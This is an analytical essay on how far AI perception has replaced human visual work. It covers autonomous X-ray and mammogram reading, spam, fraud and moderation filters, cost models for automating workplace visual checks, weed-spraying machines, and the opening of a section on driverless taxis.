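The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* describes the approval of Oxipit's ChestLink as contentious among radiologists. In a study of 1,529 patients, ChestLink recognised 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, a much higher share than the radiologists' reports did, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. High sensitivity is easy to achieve by calling nearly everything abnormal, so the amount of work the software saves radiologists depends on how many normal X-rays it clears. Oxipit, which has an interest in a high figure, puts that at 20 to 40% of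 all chest X-rays in a general hospital.

Vara's approval covers only organised screening, and at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram that the software doesn't classify as clearly normal. Around 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so the software could save radiologists a lot of reading. Vara also monitors each site and says the system returns a site to full human reading if its cancer detection or callback rates move outside set limits.

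The evidence behind the approval is less direct than the announcement suggests. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the company's main study tested the software as an aid to radiologists, not on its own. In that study of 463,094 German women, radiologists who used the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. Radiologists read every mammogram and chose when to use the software. No country has to adopt the autonomous mode, and Vara doesn't expect screening programmes to do so immediately.

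In the United States, the newest radiology products still assist doctors. In 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to two programs that draft whole reports, one from Aidoc (Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026)) and one from Harrison.ai. This status speeds up the agency's review but does not allow a company to sell the product.

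### Delayed or refuted?

Gans argues that radiologists are a canary in the coal mine. Radiology was the job most obviously at risk, so its survival should reassure workers in other jobs, whereas its decline could have had causes other than AI. The argument works only if other workers face the same conditions as radiologists. Signature rules, payment rules and insurance contracts have protected radiologists, but software developers and translators do not have these protections.

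There is a good case that these protections have only delayed replacement. Hinton was roughly right about accuracy for several common findings, and the gaps in coverage are closing. The Swedish trial cut readings by nearly half with no sign of harm. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggests that a doctor's check adds less safety than the law assumes, and the shortage of radiologists gives hospitals a strong reason to ask for the law to be changed. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has already said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him but disagrees.

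Growing employment is consistent with this case. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a complex job survives until AI can do all of its tasks, because people spend the time they save on the remaining ones. If so, the number of radiologists could keep rising until AI can do almost all of their tasks and then fall, so ten years of growth would be weak evidence about the next ten.

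The weak point is generalizing from normal images to all images. According to Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, David Lubarsky, another hospital chief, says that AI is right 99.97% of the time for low-risk patients with an "essentially negative scan". But somebody has to read the scan to know that it is negative. Results for complete reports were still poor in late 2025. According to the radiology society RSNA, a comparison of four report-writing models at its conference rated between 28% and 67% of their reports acceptable. Models have improved quickly since then, so those numbers may be out of date, but a hospital would need far better ones before it let software handle a complicated cancer case alone.

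Machines look likely to take over some of the reading of screening scans and other large batches of mostly normal images, first in countries that pay for two readings. Whether this reduces the number of radiologists depends on how many more scans doctors order. American radiologists often train for five or six years, so those who started in 2016, despite Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, finished around 2022, during a shortage. Those who start in 2026 will finish around 2032 and may expect to work into the 2060s, so they have to consider what machines will be unable to do over a much longer period.

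## Spam, fraud and content filters

Radiology software usually needs a doctor's sign-off, but filters for email, card payments and social media act on their own classifications billions of times a day. Users rarely notice them until one makes a mistake. These filters spread early because mail providers, banks and platforms already held the necessary data, and moving a message to a spam folder requires no licence.

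### From a score to a decision

A filter's model gives each item a score, ideally the probability that the item is bad. For an email, the score depends on things like the wording, the links and the sender's record. For a card payment, the model compares the amount, shop, place and time with the cardholder's habits. The operator sets a threshold, and the filter blocks everything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more bad items but blocks more good ones.

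The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let *M* be the cost of missing a bad item and *W* the cost of wrongly blocking a good one. If an item is bad with probability *p*, blocking it avoids an expected loss of *p* × *M* and adds an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *W*. Blocking is therefore worthwhile when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

Suppose a bank screens 100,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent, and each missed fraud costs $200. With made-up but consistent error counts, the total cost of both kinds of error is:

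| Block above | Frauds missed | Good payments blocked | Total if *W* = $2 | Total if *W* = $20 | Total if *W* = $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1,000 | $4,000 | $22,000 | $102,000 |
| 9% | 30 | 200 | $6,400 | $10,000 | $26,000 |
| 33% | 60 | 20 | $12,040 | $12,400 | $14,000 |
| No filter | 100 | 0 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The formula gives these three thresholds for the three values of *W*, and each is the cheapest in its own column. A $2 error might be a text message asking the customer to confirm a payment. A $100 error might be a declined card at a hotel desk that leads the customer to change banks. When each error costs $100, using the same model with a 1% threshold costs five times as much as letting all the fraud through.

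Operators also have milder options than blocking. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes software that may leave a post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a human reviewer. Which posts go to reviewers depends on how likely a violation is, how severe it would be and how fast the post is spreading.

### Email

Gmail's filter blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. That is about 14 billion a day, or roughly six for each of Gmail's 2.5 billion users (Wen 2024, *Email scams surge over the holiday*). Google also claims to stop more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If so, as few as two unwanted messages a year would reach the average user, which seems low and depends on what Google counts as spam. The 99.9% figure is a sensitivity, so it doesn't measure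 how much genuine mail ends up in the spam folder.

If each blocked message would have taken five seconds to delete, the filter saves about 7 billion hours a year, worth some $70 billion at $10 an hour. This is more than five times the similar estimate for Siri, and nearly all of it is consumer surplus.

Better classification accounts for only part of the saving. In 2019 Google added models built with TensorFlow, its machine-learning software, and began blocking about 100 million more messages a day, according to CircleID's *Gmail Is Blocking 100 Million More Spam Messages Every Day With AI* (2019). Gmail then had 1.5 billion users, so the improvement spared each of them about one message every two weeks. At five seconds a message, it was worth about $500 million a year, less than 1% of the value of the whole filter. This probably understates the benefit, since a scam that gets past the older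 filter can do its victim far more harm than the loss of five seconds.

Spammers also change their methods in response to the filter, a problem that doesn't arise when classifying the photos in ImageNet. Google scans more than 300 billion attachments a week and finds that 63% of the malicious documents it blocks differ from one day to the next. A model that was no longer updated would soon miss many of them, so Google has to keep spending money to maintain the same accuracy.

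### Card payments

Card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, on $51.92 trillion of purchases and cash withdrawals, according to Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026). That is 6.4 cents per $100, down from 6.6 cents in 2023. In Australia, the rate fell from 7.8 to 7.2 cents per $100 in the year to June 2025, based on figures in AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot*.

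Nilson Report's *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI* credits AI with the improvement. Fraud losses fell by about $1 billion worldwide, but banks also changed other security measures, and there is no comparison group to isolate AI's effect. Fraud losses also leave out wrongly declined payments. A bank can reduce fraud by declining more payments, and Nilson Report describes card issuers as balancing fraud prevention against approval rates. A perfect filter could save at most another 6.4 cents per $100. The fraud that filters already prevent is probably worth much more, but nobody can measure it, because criminals would try more often if stealing were easier.

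European law helps limit payment fraud by requiring banks, in most cases, to ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024* reports that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where this rule does not apply. Payments abroad may be riskier anyway, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

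Criminals have responded by deceiving the customer instead of the bank. Card fraud losses in the area rose by only 4% in 2024, to €1.3 billion, while losses to bank transfer fraud rose by 24%, to €2.5 billion, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Payment Expert (2025) reports that more than half of the transfer fraud, by value, involved manipulating the payer. A caller might pose as the bank and persuade someone to move their savings to a "safe" account. Because the customer uses their own phone and password, many of the signals a filter relies on look normal.

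Total payment fraud in the area rose from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion but stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments, according to the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025). This is far below the rate for card payments because the total includes very large bank transfers. Filters and identity checks have therefore kept fraud roughly in proportion to payments.

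### Posts and videos

TikTok removed 188.3 million of the 42.2 billion videos that users published between April and June 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Automated systems made 97.4% of the removals, up from "over 80%" in TikTok's December 2024 announcement. TikTok took down 99.5% of the removed videos before any user reported them, and later reinstated 6.3 million (about 3%) after appeals.

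The 99.5% is a share of the videos TikTok removed, not of all the videos that broke its rules, so it doesn't measure sensitivity. A filter that found only one in a thousand of the bad videos would score 100% if users reported none of the others. Measuring sensitivity would require checking a random sample of the videos that stayed up.

Facebook's figures for the European Union in the first half of 2025 show which rules software can enforce. The percentages below come from Meta's counts:

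| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Complaints leading to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16% |
| All reasons | 23.8 million | 81% | 35% |

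Software can often recognise nudity from the picture alone, but it needs context to tell whether "I'll kill you" is a threat or a joke between friends. Some automatic removals need little perception. Part of Meta's software looks for exact or near-exact copies of material the company has already judged to break its rules, and another part limits how fast an account can post.

The low base rate of bad posts matters here too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that the company wrongly removed fewer than one in a thousand of all posts on Facebook and Instagram, but that about one removal in ten was a mistake. Social Media Today quotes TikTok as reporting a better figure, with 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 "confirmed as correct". However, TikTok reinstated 8.8 million of the 184 million videos it removed in early 2026, according to Associated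 Press of Pakistan's *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan*. That is 4.8%, twice the error rate that 97.6% implies, and it includes only mistakes that TikTok corrected. The two figures cover different periods, so they need not contradict each other, but TikTok's own rate probably leaves out some errors.

### What these services would be like without filters

Filters are arguably more important than their effect on jobs suggests. If people spent 20 seconds checking each of the 42.2 billion videos uploaded to TikTok in one quarter, the work would take about 470,000 full-time workers. Nilson Report (2025) counts 550 billion card transactions in 2024 at the largest companies that process them for shops. At 30 seconds each, checking them would take 2.3 million people, and customers would have to wait at the till. Nobody ever employed these people, so an estimate based on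 existing wages would miss most of what the filters do.

Filters also remove fake accounts. Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the European Union in the first half of 2025, 97% of them automatically. It has about 264 million active users there, according to Social Media Today. If Facebook stopped removing fake accounts and they kept appearing at the same rate, they would outnumber real users in little more than a year. This exaggerates the danger, because people who lose a fake account often open another. Meta (2026) estimates that, even with the filters, 4 to 5% of Facebook's daily users in late 2025 were fake.

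Email, card payments and social media are all older than modern neural networks, and may not need machine perception to exist. Without good filters, platforms could restrict who may post or act only on users' complaints, banks could ask for more proof of identity, and mail providers could accept messages only from known senders. The services would be smaller and less convenient, but nobody knows by how much.

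In January 2025, Meta stopped scanning automatically for every kind of violation and concentrated on serious ones such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. A Meta executive said the old approach had led to "too many mistakes", according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Part of that drop may be ordinary fluctuation, since the figure a year earlier was 436 million.

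Violent content and harassment increased, but Facebook kept running. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that by August the company had cut its enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. Social Media Today objected that a company that removes much less will naturally make fewer mistakes. One would expect a higher removal threshold to cause both the increase in harmful content and the drop in mistakes, even without a better model. The test also doesn't show what would happen without filters, because Meta kept most of them.

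### Are filters now replacing moderators?

Platforms employ thousands of people to review what their filters cannot decide, but they have begun to employ fewer. TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the European Union in October 2024 and 3,738 in its latest count, a fall of 41%, according to Social Media Today. Meta cut its EU moderators from about 7,700 to 5,900 over a few months in 2026.

Meta attributes its plans to better software. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes early tests in which new systems caught more than twice as many sexual solicitations as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta ran these tests itself and chose which results to publish, but it is directly claiming better-than-human performance on real posts. People still write the rules, train and check the models, and decide appeals from users who have lost their accounts.

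The two companies have cut about 4,400 moderators in the European Union and still use more than 9,600, both small numbers in a region with around 200 million workers.

### Who bears the cost of a wrongful block?

The threshold formula gives the best threshold for whoever's costs are used in it. Suppose a wrongful block does $100 of damage, but the operator bears only $2 of it and the full $200 loss from each missed fraud. In the example above, the operator would choose the 1% threshold, raising the total damage from $14,000 to $102,000. A social platform loses almost nothing when it closes one account by mistake, while the owner may lose customers, contacts and years of photographs.

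Appeals correct some of these errors. Users in the European Union have appealed 165 million moderation decisions since the Digital Services Act gave them the right to, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). People mostly appeal when they think they are right, so the 30% is not the overall error rate. But many people whose posts are wrongly removed never appeal. If one in ten of Facebook's 23.8 million removals in the table was wrong, Facebook made about 2.4 million mistakes, but it restored only about 790,000 posts after complaints.

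The risk of wrongful removal also varies between users. Facebook later restored 5.9% of the Slovenian posts that its software had removed or restricted, 10.7% of the English ones and 23.1% of the Italian ones. Some of the difference may come from how often people complain. The risk can also change suddenly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025.

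Users who lose an appeal to the platform can turn to outside bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases where it could see the disputed content. It overturned 52% of decisions to remove something and 63% of decisions to leave something up. These are disputed cases, not a random sample, but moving a platform's threshold would reduce one kind of error and increase the other, so a platform that makes both needs a better model or better reviewers.

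People who lose a whole account have the least recourse. By March 2026 the centre had received more than 14,000 requests to review suspensions, of which over 5,000 were within its remit. Platforms supplied the content it needed to reach a judgment in fewer than 150 of those eligible cases. When a platform sends nothing, the centre can decide in the user's favour by default, but its decisions are not binding, so the account may stay closed.

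## Visual checks in ordinary jobs

A bank or a social network runs one filter over billions of items, so the cost of building it is tiny per item. Most visual checks at work cover far fewer items. A nurse checks that a tray holds the right instruments, a shop assistant notices an empty shelf, and a baker makes sure the flour hasn't spoiled. Software could learn many of these checks, but somebody has to pay to build it, and each check may take only a few minutes of one person's day.

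*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many of these checks American businesses could automate at a profit. The researchers, most of them at MIT, identified the visual tasks in US job descriptions, asked workers how accurate each task must be, estimated what a system that accurate would cost, and compared that cost with wages. They did not count how many checks firms have actually automated.

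### Which tasks count as visual

O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of job descriptions, lists 1,016 occupations and more than 19,000 tasks. It links each task to more general activities, such as inspecting items for damage. Svanberg and colleagues chose 190 activities that software might do from images, which left 1,922 combinations of task and activity. They reviewed these by hand and kept 420 as vision tasks, of which 414 exist in non-farm businesses.

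Many O*NET entries mix looking with other work, so the group often counted only the visual part of an entry. For example, they counted interpreting an ultrasound image but not operating the machine. They left out checks that need a new standard every time, such as judging whether costumes look right under stage lights. They also left out reading gauges that could send their data straight to a computer, and looking that adds no work to the rest of a task, as when a prison officer searches a cell.

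### What a system costs

To find out how accurate the software has to be, the group asked people who knew each job for the highest error rate a worker could have and still be qualified. About nine people answered for each task, and the average was 8%, or 92% accuracy. Ordinary visual work therefore often tolerates more mistakes than the record-setting systems made on ImageNet. The answers are rough, since few people keep track of their own error rate.

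Let *E* be the cost of building the system, *D* the cost of collecting examples and training on them, *M* the engineers' yearly maintenance, and *R* the yearly cost of retraining and running it. With a working life of five years and a discount rate of 5%, the cost in today's money is:

cost = *E* + *D* + Σ (*M* + *R*) / 1.05ᵗ, summed over *t* = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4

Running the software costs almost nothing. At the prices the group used, an hour on a rented graphics processor cost 34 cents and was enough to classify about 50 million pictures. Examples are a different matter, because the number needed rises very steeply with accuracy. In the group's formula, the error rate falls only with the 0.12th power of the number of examples:

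error rate ∝ (number of examples)^(−0.12)

Halving the error rate therefore takes about 320 times as many examples (2^(1/0.12)). If 10,000 pictures are enough for an error rate of 10%, an error rate of 5% takes about 3.2 million. At ten cents a picture, the cost rises from $1,000 to $320,000. The experiments behind the formula stopped at 95% accuracy. About 40% of the tasks need more than that, so the cost for those tasks is an extrapolation.

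Accuracy beyond what the job requires has no value in this calculation, because the firm saves the same wage either way. This assumption is reasonable for spotting an empty shelf, but it would understate the value of a more accurate system where mistakes are very expensive.

The engineering costs come from a six-month project at IBM, which cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. That project forecast demand and did not involve images, so a large fixed cost in the model is based on one project from another field. As a check, Svanberg and colleagues also priced a "bare-bones" system, with free data, free computing and two part-time engineers. It costs $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain.

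### The bakery

The group's example is a small bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking ingredient quality makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, or $2,880 per baker, so the bakery spends about $14,000 a year on it.

A dollar a year for five years, starting now, is worth $4.55 today at a 5% discount rate. The most that software could save this bakery is therefore about $65,000 over its whole life. The engineering alone would cost far more:

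| | Bare-bones system | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Building it | $165,000 | $1,765,000 |
| Five years of maintenance | $558,000 | $1,104,000 |
| Total in today's money | $723,000 | $2,869,000 |
| Bakers needed to break even | about 55 | about 220 |

The last row shows the minimum viable scale, the amount of work at which the machine costs the same as the people it would replace. Below that scale, people are cheaper even if the software never makes a mistake. The figure of 220 bakers for the full system is an underestimate because the total leaves out data and computing.

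The calculation treats $48,000 as the full cost of employing a baker, as does Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers. If $48,000 were only the salary, benefits would add about 45%, and the break-even points would fall to about 38 and 150 bakers. A shop with five bakers would still be far below both.

Even $14,000 a year is optimistic for the small bakery. The software would save less than a third of one person's time, spread over five bakers, so the owner couldn't cut a job. A baker also sees the flour while measuring it, so one could argue that this check takes no extra time and shouldn't count as a vision task.

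### What pays, and for whom

At least one vision task appears in 36% of American non-farm jobs, but these tasks take up only a small part of each job. Together they account for 1.6% of pay. The share worth automating depends mostly on how many workers one system can serve:

| | Share of vision-task pay worth automating | Share of all non-farm pay |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own system | 23% | 0.4% |
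| Each firm builds a bare-bones system | 49% | 0.8% |
| One system per task serves the whole economy | 88% | 1.4% |

The typical employee works at a firm with 500 to 749 staff, where almost none of the visual work is worth automating. A firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. This fits a survey that Svanberg and colleagues cite, in which fewer than 6% of firms used AI but those firms employed 18% of workers.

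The 23% figure is fairly stable when one assumption changes at a time. The most favourable change in costs raises it to 33%, and assuming that a system delivers twice the value of the worker it replaces raises it to 30%. The figure is stable because the costs of different visual tasks vary enormously. Some tasks wouldn't be worth automating with a $1,000 system, while others would justify spending more than $100 million.

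One assumption probably makes the estimate too low for large chains. Svanberg and colleagues had no data on how many people do each job in each firm, so they assumed that a single workplace has ten occupations of equal size and that the number grows slowly as a firm opens more workplaces. A coffee chain with 35,000 shops would then have 136 occupations, each with less than 1% of the staff, although most of its employees make coffee. They argue that even if every firm had just one occupation, each task would be worth only about ten times as much. If each doubling in value adds about seven percentage points, the 23% would rise to roughly 45%. That would be a much larger share of visual work, but still under 1% of all pay.

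The group also tested whether its measures predict which American occupations had a higher risk of unemployment between 2010 and 2020. The measures explained 10.9% of the variation, slightly more than the best older measures of exposure. This only weakly supports the cost model, because firms had automated few visual checks by 2020. The measures may be higher for occupations that were insecure for other reasons.

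### Sharing one system

Renting the software would solve the small bakery's problem. Eleven bakeries of its size could share the cost of a bare-bones system, and 44 could share the engineering cost of a full one. A service would be worth up to $1,200 a month to each bakery. Svanberg and colleagues find that most of the gain comes from sharing within an industry, so a supplier wouldn't have to serve the whole economy.

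But such a service has to work in kitchens with different lighting, containers and suppliers. Brookings calls the cost of adapting a general system to each user the "last mile" problem. One manufacturer that Svanberg and colleagues studied wanted to identify its spare parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. No outside vendor had pictures of those parts, and a firm may not want to share such data. A vendor also has to win customers. Svanberg and colleagues quote a success rate as low as 20% for sales of business software, though that number comes from a sales blog.

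Barcodes avoided most of these costs because manufacturers agreed to print the same kind of pattern on every product, whereas a camera that inspects flour has no standard pattern to read.

Automation could also reach more firms if systems became cheaper. If costs fell by half every year from 2022, tasks accounting for about half of vision-task pay would be worth automating within single firms by 2026. If costs fell by 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. General-purpose models that don't have to be built separately for each task could cut engineering costs, but Svanberg and colleagues expected most firms to need some customisation for years.

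### When software does part of the check

The 2024 calculation gives a firm two choices: the machine does the whole visual task, or a person does. In practice software can do the easy part and leave the rest. Members of the same group added this option two years later. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, write the firm's cost in a form that simplifies to:

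cost = *W* × (1 − *v* × *r*) + *K*

*W* is the wage bill for the task, *v* is the share of the task that is visual, *r* is the share of that visual work the software saves, and *K* is the cost of the software. A van driver who inspects the vehicle each morning mostly looks, but also listens to the engine and feels the tyres. If 80% of the inspection is visual and the software saves 90% of that part, it saves 72% of the driver's time on the task. A more accurate system increases both *r* and *K*, so the firm picks the accuracy that minimises its total cost, *W*(1 − *vr*) + *K*.

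To get from accuracy to time saved, Li and colleagues measure how much uncertainty the software removes. Suppose a warehouse worker has to say which of eight equally likely products is in a box. Three yes-or-no questions settle it, since each one halves the options. If the software narrows the choice to two products, one question remains, and it has saved two thirds of the work. In general:

*r* = (*U* − *A*) / (*U* − *Q*)

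Here *U* is the uncertainty at the start, *A* is the uncertainty left after the software has run, and *Q* is the uncertainty acceptable at the end of the job. In the example, *r* is (3 − 1) / (3 − 0).

The group trained an image-recognition model in 80 set-ups to see how quickly uncertainty falls. With two categories, such as "damaged" and "undamaged", a small set-up saved 80% of the human work and a medium one 91%. With 500 categories, they saved 35% and 75%. Simple checks are therefore cheap to automate almost completely, unlike tasks such as telling hundreds of animal species apart.

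Li and colleagues assume that a person can pick up exactly where the machine stopped, which is the weak step in their argument. They support it with laboratory experiments from the 1950s, in which people took longer to react the more uncertain the choice was, but those choices took seconds at most. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues described earlier, AI predictions should have reduced radiologists' uncertainty about chest X-rays, but the radiologists became about 4% slower. If other workers also recheck everything the software has done, partial automation saves much less than the formula implies.

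Li and colleagues find that 10.8% of vision-task pay is worth automating when each firm builds its own systems, with 2.4 percentage points from full automation and 8.4 from partial automation. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because nearly all firms are small. The share of pay worth automating would rise to 96.7% if firms in the same narrow industry shared systems, and to 99.6% if the whole economy shared them.

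Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome, but their figures support this only for firms that build their own systems. If the whole economy shared one system for each task, software would fully automate 95.8% of the visual work, and partial automation would account for only 3.8 percentage points.

The occupations with the largest share of work to automate are fairly small. With systems shared across an industry, software could take over 24% of the work for airport security screeners, 17% for casino surveillance officers, 16% for orthodontists and 14% for lifeguards. Adding up tasks can overstate the savings. A pool that automates the watching still needs someone on hand to pull people out of the water, so it may not save any wages.

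### Why 23% became 10.8%

Allowing partial automation should make more work worth automating, yet the firm-level figure fell by half. Li and colleagues do not reconcile the two results, but several changes in their method raise the cost of a system or reduce the work it can save:

| | Svanberg and colleagues, 2024 | Li and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy required | worst acceptable error rate | typical error rate |
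| Cost of building | $1.77 million | $2.14 million |
| Yearly maintenance | $243,000 | $295,000 |
| Retraining | once a year | six times a year |
| Tasks with several parts | one system | separate data and training for each part |
| Non-visual part of a task | included | removed |
| Workers per firm | equal-sized occupations | industry's average mix of occupations |

The accuracy requirement probably matters a good deal. A typical worker makes fewer mistakes than the worst one an employer would keep, and small improvements in accuracy are expensive. Frequent retraining also raises the cost. Over five years, each example costs 5.5 times its initial price with one retraining a year and 28 times with six, assuming every retraining needs fresh data. But in the 2024 paper's tests, changing only the retraining schedule had a fairly small effect, so the schedule can't explain the whole drop.

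When engineering costs are shared across the economy, the difference is reversed, at 99.6% against 88%. Those costs hardly matter when they are spread over millions of workers. Most of the remaining cost comes from reaching high accuracy, and Li and colleagues replaced the 2024 formula for that cost with one from their own experiments.

The disagreement also looks smaller as a share of all pay. Li and colleagues estimate that the visual work worth automating across the entire economy makes up under 4% of pay. Nearly all visual work is worth automating at that scale, so 10.8% of it is at most about 0.4% of pay, the same as the firm-level figure from 2024. A reader who doubts both percentages can still conclude that visual checks make up a small part of what employers pay for.

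### How much could the economy gain?

If software did all these visual tasks for free, Hulten's theorem implies that output would rise by about 0.8%, because the tasks make up 1.6% of pay and pay is roughly half of national income. With the upper limit of 4% of pay, output would rise by at most 2%. Spread over ten years, the 0.8% gain would add 0.08 percentage points a year to growth. If each firm has to build its own systems, the total gain is below 0.2%, before paying for the software.

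The economist Daron Acemoglu used the 23% for a much broader purpose. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimated how much all recent AI, including chatbots, will raise total factor productivity over ten years. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

20% of tasks exposed to AI × 23% of those worth automating × 14% average cost saving ≈ 0.66%

The 20% comes from a study of language models by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere. The cost saving comes from early experiments in which AI cut labour costs by just over a quarter, and labour makes up about half of total costs. Acemoglu treats 0.66% as an upper limit, and lowers it to 0.53% because those experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear right answer. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives a higher estimate for total output, 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade, because that figure includes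 the extra investment that AI brings.

The 23% doesn't fit this use well. Svanberg and colleagues calculated it for image recognition, at the prices of about 2022, with each firm building its own system. MIT's article describes it as the share that firms could profitably automate within ten years, but it is a snapshot, and the same paper has a separate forecast of how the share will grow. Language models also reach most customers as a shared service, sold by the amount they use. Keeping Acemoglu's other two numbers and changing only this one gives a wide range:

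| Share worth automating | Where it comes from | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10.8% | Li and colleagues, each firm alone | 0.3% |
| 23% | Svanberg and colleagues, each firm alone | 0.66% |
| 88% | Svanberg and colleagues, one system for everyone | 2.5% |

Language models probably fall somewhere between the last two rows. Svanberg and colleagues note that language skills carry over between settings better than visual skills do, and that firms already store a lot of text. But a chatbot that answers customers still needs information about the firm's products.

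Critics' more basic objection is that the calculation leaves out most of the ways a technology can raise output. It includes gains from software taking over or speeding up work that people do now, but omits new products, faster scientific research, and improvements to work that machines already do, such as a better fraud filter. The last omission could be a big one, since the electric motor brought its gains in factories that were already mechanised.

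Acemoglu leaves these out because generative AI affects different tasks from earlier automation, some of the new tasks it creates will be harmful (online manipulation, for example), and large scientific advances seem unlikely to affect output within ten years. The critics find these reasons unconvincing, and the last one looks weaker as AI gets better at research. The calculation also assumes that AI's abilities will stay at the level of early chatbots for a decade. It is best read as an estimate of the savings from using the AI of about 2023 in existing jobs. Such an estimate for ordinary visual checks is less likely to miss something large, because the work is well defined and few new products depend on it.

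### Weeds that nobody used to look at

Some visual work has no wages attached because nobody did it before machines did, such as the screening of billions of videos by TikTok's filters. Camera-guided farm sprayers are a physical example. Farmers have usually sprayed herbicide over the whole of a large soybean field, including the parts without weeds. Simple light sensors have been able to spot green plants on bare soil since the 1990s, but they can't tell a weed from a crop. Neural networks can, so sprayers can now target single weeds among growing crops.

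The best-known system is See & Spray, from the American machinery maker John Deere. It has 36 cameras along a boom 120 feet (37 metres) wide. Software examines the pictures as the machine moves and opens only the nozzles above weeds. At 12 miles an hour, the boom passes over about 2,100 square feet a second, or an acre roughly every 20 seconds.

According to John Deere, customers used the system on more than a million acres in 2024 and more than 5 million in 2025. The company said they used 59% less herbicide on average in 2024 and nearly 50% less in 2025. These figures cover only herbicides that kill weeds on contact or through their leaves, because farmers still spray the whole field with the kind that stops seeds from sprouting. The saving may have fallen because the first buyers had cleaner fields, which need less spraying. John Deere also reported saving nearly 31 million gallons of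 herbicide mix in 2025, but the mix is mostly water.

Suppose herbicide for one pass costs $20 an acre, and spraying only the weeds would halve that. A worker with a tank who took an hour to spray the weeds on an acre, for $20, would save the farmer $10 in herbicide, a net loss of $10 an acre. The job therefore never existed, and no table of wages could include it. The 2024 study would have left this job out anyway, because it excludes farms and counts only savings on labour.

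The savings are still modest. Saving $10 an acre on 5 million acres comes to $50 million a year, before the cost of the equipment and any fees. American farmers plant roughly 180 million acres of corn and soybeans. Treating all of it once a year would save about $1.8 billion, or 0.006% of national output. Farmers benefit, and less herbicide ends up in soil and water, but it would take hundreds of uses this size to reach 2% of output.

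### Driving

The largest omission is driving, which depends on sight more than almost any task in the list. Svanberg and colleagues excluded tasks that need very complex equipment besides the vision software, and named driving and flying as examples. About 4 million Americans drive trucks, vans, buses or taxis for a living. They earn roughly 2% of all wages, more than the 1.6% paid for all the visual tasks in the study combined.

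## Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi acts several times a second on what its software perceives, so a mistake can injure someone before anyone has checked it. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest American service and publishes far more data than its competitors, so most of the evidence concerns its cars.

### From sensors to steering

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The car has to go through several steps to respond:

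| Step | What it does |
|---|---|
| Sensing | Cameras record images, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves |
| Detection | The software finds an object in the data and labels it "pedestrian" |
| Tracking | It links successive detections to the same person and works out their speed and direction |
| Prediction | It estimates how likely the person is to stop, walk on or turn back |
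| Planning | It chooses a path and speed that are safe and legal and still get the passenger to the destination |
| Control | It brakes and steers |
| Remote help | If the software can't decide what to do, it asks a person in an operations centre |

Of the steps a driverless taxi's software must perform, only detection resembles the ImageNet contest. Detection is harder in a car because the software has to find every relevant object, including those half hidden behind others, and locate each one. Newer systems train one large neural network to do several of these steps together, but the car still needs all of them.

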